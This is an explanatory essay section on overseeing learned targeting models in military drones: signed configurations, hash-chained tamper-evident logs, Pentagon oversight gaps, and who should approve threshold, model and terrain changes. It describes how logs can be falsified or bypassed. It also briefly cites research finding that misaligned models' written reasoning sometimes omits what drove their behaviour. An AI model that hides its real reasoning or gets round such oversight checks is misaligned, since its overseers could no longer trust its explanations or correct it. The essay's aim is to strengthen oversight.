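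A single mistake can also affect more drones when a central office retrains the model for everyone. Suppose 50 crews have ten drones each, and each retraining has a one-in-50 chance of introducing a serious fault. If each crew retrains its own model, on average one crew and its ten drones will have the fault. If a central office retrains one model and sends it to every crew, there is a 98 per cent chance that no drone has the fault and a 2 per cent chance that all 500 do. The average is ten drones either way, but an army can absorb the loss of ten drones much more easily than the failure of 500 at once.

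Local retraining is still not the better choice, because a central office can test one model thoroughly, while 50 local models would need 50 sets of tests. Crews would also soon copy each other's files. As with threat libraries, the office should try its model on a few drones first if there is time.

### How a signed configuration works

The same software that makes retraining risky can make other local changes safer. Someone can test a range of values for a setting beforehand, and the weapon can reject any value outside it. For example, an independent reviewer might have evidence that a drone's model works over open farmland with a decision threshold of 0.85 or more. The settings can also come in a signed configuration, a file that the weapon loads only if the right organisation has approved it.

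1. The reviewer writes a file that states the model version, the permitted thresholds, the permitted area, the drones it is for, an expiry date and a serial number.
2. A computer reduces the file to a hash, a short string of characters that acts as a fingerprint. Changing one digit of the file gives a completely different hash, and there is no known practical way to make another file with the same one.
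3. The reviewer signs the hash with a private key, a secret number that should never leave a protected device in the reviewer's office.
4. The drone calculates the hash for itself and checks the signature with a matching public key. The public key can check a signature but cannot create one, so capturing a drone does not let an enemy approve new settings.
5. The drone checks that the file is meant for it, that the date has not passed and that the serial number is higher than the last one, which stops anyone from reloading a file that the reviewer has withdrawn. If any check fails, the drone keeps its existing settings.

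The crew can still, for example, set the threshold at 0.85 in the morning and 0.95 in the afternoon, when refugees start using the road, without asking anyone. If the new model turns out badly, the reviewer can sign the old settings again under a higher serial number. Better still, the first file can name the previous version as a permitted fallback, so that a crew with no radio link can go back to it by themselves.

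An expiry date is useful because temporary permissions tend to become permanent. But it should take effect between missions, since a defensive weapon that lost its automatic mode during an attack could get people killed. The expiry date also depends on the weapon's clock, which should be tested too, given the Patriot's clock error in 1991.

A signature proves that the holder of the key approved the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the tests were any good. The lock also depends on the key staying secret. If the reviewer lends it to a commander to save time, the commander can approve any file, much as with the Minuteman lock, whose code every crew reportedly knew. A skilled crew might also replace the drone's computer, so the manufacturer has to make the part that checks signatures hard to remove.

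### How a tamper-evident log works

An ordinary configuration log is a list that anyone with access can edit. A tamper-evident log makes editing easy to detect, by including in each entry the hash of the entry before it. Here is an invented one with very short hashes:

| Entry | What happened | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 06.10: Sergeant A loads configuration 41 | – | 7c1e |
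| 2 | 06.42: Lieutenant B changes threshold from 0.95 to 0.85 | 7c1e | a093 |
| 3 | 07.15: Lieutenant B changes mode from consent to automatic | a093 | 52fd |

Suppose the 07.15 change leads to an attack on a bus, and the lieutenant edits entry 2 to show that the threshold stayed at 0.95. The hash of entry 2 changes to, say, d816. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, a093, so the two no longer match. To hide the edit, the lieutenant has to recalculate entry 3 and every entry after it.

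Someone with a computer could do that in a second, or delete the last entries. The drone should therefore send its latest hash to another unit at regular intervals. If battalion headquarters received 52fd at 07.20, someone will notice if a rewritten log has a different hash for that time. The hash is short enough to send easily even over a poor radio link, and nobody can work out the settings from it.

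The system can still record a false entry. If Lieutenant B used Sergeant A's password, the log will keep the wrong name. Units share passwords when logging in is slow, so giving each person a physical card would probably improve the log more than stronger cryptography would.

Such a log would have shown the Bureau which torpedoes the captains had altered, even if they left the changes out of their patrol reports. But it would also have given captains who expected punishment more reason to keep using a trigger they distrusted. A log therefore works best alongside a quick way to request a change, like the one the Air Force provides for threat libraries.

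### What a log cannot do

A log does not stop anyone from making a bad decision. The tapes on *Vincennes* helped the investigators but not the crew. A log can deter people who worry about being found out, but it has little effect on people who think they are right.

Many drones also destroy their logs because they are designed to explode on the target. The ground station can keep a copy of everything the crew set before launch, which covers most of the settings that matter. Changes made in flight are harder to preserve if the enemy is jamming the link. An investigator might then know the threshold at take-off but not whether the operator changed it ten minutes later.

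The record of a learned system's decision is also incomplete. The log can hold the picture, the model version and the score, for example 0.91 for "military truck", but not the reason for the score in a form that a person could read. Adding a language model's written explanation would not solve this, because the explanation may not match what produced the decision. Wang and colleagues found that some misaligned models only sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" character in their written reasoning. A better method is to keep the exact model and picture, then run the model again with parts of the picture covered. If the score drops sharply when an investigator covers the shadow next to the vehicle, the model was relying on the shadow.

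Finally, someone has to read the log. If 500 drones each produce 20 entries a day, reading one day's logs at a minute per entry takes 167 hours. Software can pick out the few entries that matter, such as those showing that a threshold has been at the bottom of its range for a week, but a person with authority still has to act on them. Israeli recordings exposed the Patriot clock error only because an office in Alabama looked at them.

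Three of ten project officials surveyed for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, did not know whether anyone would monitor their system, which gives some reason to doubt that the Pentagon has arranged for such monitoring. The other seven said that someone would monitor their system's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Target recognition was among the uses that the auditors examined.

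That is better than the headline figure suggests. The answers date from the summer of 2025, so some projects may have settled the question since. GAO also warned that ten projects cannot represent a department with at least 378 uses of AI. But monitoring outputs does not necessarily include reading a configuration log. A person could watch a drone's matches and see their number double without learning that someone had lowered the threshold.

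The Pentagon's central office for responsible AI would struggle to help. It had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and its officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). A council meant to share advice between the services did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four parts of the department said that more cooperation could have helped with their problems in those months. The Pentagon leaves most of the work to the services, so the empty posts may matter less than the lack of a named person in each project. Representative Don Bacon complained at a 2025 hearing of "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

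The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing problem but, according to KJZZ, had done neither by 22 October. Hegseth had argued in January that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "the impacts of imperfect alignment". That argument may have merit for testing, but it is a poor argument against logs. The weapon records entries automatically, so the crew lose no time, and the people who review them can work hundreds of miles from the fighting.

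### Who should approve four kinds of change

The studies of model updates propose technical remedies, such as returning doubtful cases to the old version or watching a model's internal signals for early signs of trouble, but they do not discuss military authority. The American directive requires tests and senior reviews but leaves the detailed limits for crews to manuals and orders. The division below is an inference from those findings and the earlier cases, and no government is known to have adopted all of it.

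| Change | Who should approve it | What they need first |
|---|---|---|
| Looser threshold | The commander, within the signed range; an independent reviewer below it | A check of the objects that the lower threshold would add |
| New model weights | The design authority; the commander decides when to load them | Regression tests, with a list of negative flips |
| Use in untested terrain | An officer above the unit's commander, or the senior officials if the terrain is outside their approval | Recordings from the new terrain, with an operator approving every target meanwhile |
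| Switching off the log | Nobody in the unit or its chain of command | Evidence that logging itself endangers the weapon |

Loosening the threshold does not change the model, so the reviewer can test the likely values in advance and a commander can switch between them in seconds. Setting the threshold below the tested minimum requires the same independent check as for Lavender.

A unit should never decide on its own to install new weights, even if it collected the data and the new model seems better. Crews have pictures that the laboratory lacks, so they should send these in and get a tested model back quickly. The best evidence on how fast this can go in a long war would come from Ukraine, whose forces fly drones that use machine vision to stay on a target when jamming cuts the pilot's link. To settle the question, that evidence would have to cover who approves a new model, what tests come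 first and how often units go back to the old one.

Untested terrain is the easiest of the four to miss, since a crew can take a drone tested over farmland to a city without changing any setting. A permitted area in the signed file would at least block automatic attacks there. But jamming often cuts off a drone's satellite navigation, and the drone may then be unable to determine its location, so the commander has to remain responsible for this limit. Two days of flights over the city with attacks disabled would give the reviewer recordings of local traffic at little risk to people on the ground.

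The log needs the strictest rule because turning it off hides every other change. Crews and commanders can have decent reasons to want it off. Sending its entries by radio can reveal a crew's position, and American commanders in 1991 feared that recorders would shut down their Patriots. The crew can easily solve the first problem by recording entries without sending them. The second requires a recorder that can fail without affecting the weapon. If the log breaks in combat, the weapon should keep working, but when there is time an operator should approve each target until someone repairs the log.

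### Should anyone be allowed to tighten a setting?

One simple rule would let anyone in the crew tighten a setting and reserve loosening for a few. It has a sound basis for some settings. Let *s*(*x*) be the score that the model gives to object *x*, and *t* the threshold. If the crew raise the threshold to *t*′, then

{*x* : *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*′} ⊆ {*x* : *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*}.

After the threshold is raised, the drone may attack only things it could already attack. Raising it therefore cannot add a new kind of mistake, and a worried operator can do it without test results. The same is true of shrinking the area or shortening the mission. New weights can add new kinds of mistake because they replace *s* itself. A retrained model may attack half as many objects as the old one and still attack an ambulance that the old one would have left alone, so no update to the model should count as tightening.

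The rule can fail when a setting looks stricter than it is. For example, a Patriot crew that switches to manual identification as a precaution can expose more aircraft to automatic fire. The designers should work out which changes shrink the set of permitted targets, given every other setting, and mark only those as changes anyone may make.

It fails more seriously for weapons that protect people. The defences of USS *Stark* were in a restrictive state when two missiles hit the ship. A nervous operator who raises the threshold on a base's anti-drone gun also makes that decision for everyone else on the base, and for a neighbouring unit that expects the gun to cover its side. An enemy who got into the network could disarm a whole force by tightening every weapon's settings at once.

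The rule therefore suits a drone that searches for targets much better than a gun that guards a camp. For the gun, any operator should be able to stop a particular engagement, but only the commander should tighten the general setting, and the weapon should immediately alert everyone who depends on it. In both cases, tightening should work only from the weapon's own controls, one weapon at a time.

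A crew will hesitate to take a precaution if they need a colonel's signature to undo it, so the commander should be able to restore the previous signed setting without new approval. But restoring it is itself a change, and the screen should show what the weapon will do next. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" in 2003 needed to know that.

### Emergency changes with an immediate report

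Another proposal would let a commander go outside the permitted range in an emergency, provided the commander reports it at once. The case for it is that rules written in peacetime will sometimes be wrong, and the people who could correct them may be out of reach. If an attack is coming and the anti-drone gun is not targeting a new type of drone, its commander should not have to wait for a link to headquarters. Without a lawful way to act, some commanders will act unlawfully and keep quiet about it, as the submarine captains did.

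This exception is weak because even a quick report arrives after the shot, and because the commander decides what counts as an emergency. The Israeli officers who reportedly demanded more targets from Lavender's users may well have felt that the shortage of targets was an emergency. An exception this broad could become normal practice within weeks.

A narrower exception would provide most of the benefit. The reviewer could test and sign a few emergency configurations beforehand and store them on the weapon, locked until the commander and a second officer both enter their cards. One configuration might lower the anti-drone gun's threshold within two miles of the base for six hours. The commander would decide when to use a configuration but could not create one during an attack. No configuration could include new weights, because nobody can test those during an attack. The weapon would generate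 the report automatically and send it when the link came back.

The narrower rule does not cover an emergency that nobody foresaw. A commander could still fall back on direct control, with an operator choosing each target and the learned model only flagging possible ones. That may be enough against a few slow drones, but it would not be against a large swarm, and the base might suffer losses that an untested setting could have prevented. Accepting that risk seems justified for weapons near civilians or friendly aircraft, and less clearly so for a ship alone at sea.

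Someone outside the unit should read every emergency report within a day and either extend the change, withdraw it or ask for a proper test. The number of reports also helps the reviewer judge whether the ordinary range is right. If one battery uses its emergency setting once a year, the range is probably about right. If ten batteries use theirs every week, either the reviewer has set the range too tightly or the batteries' commanders have stopped treating it as a limit, and the logs should help the reviewer tell which.
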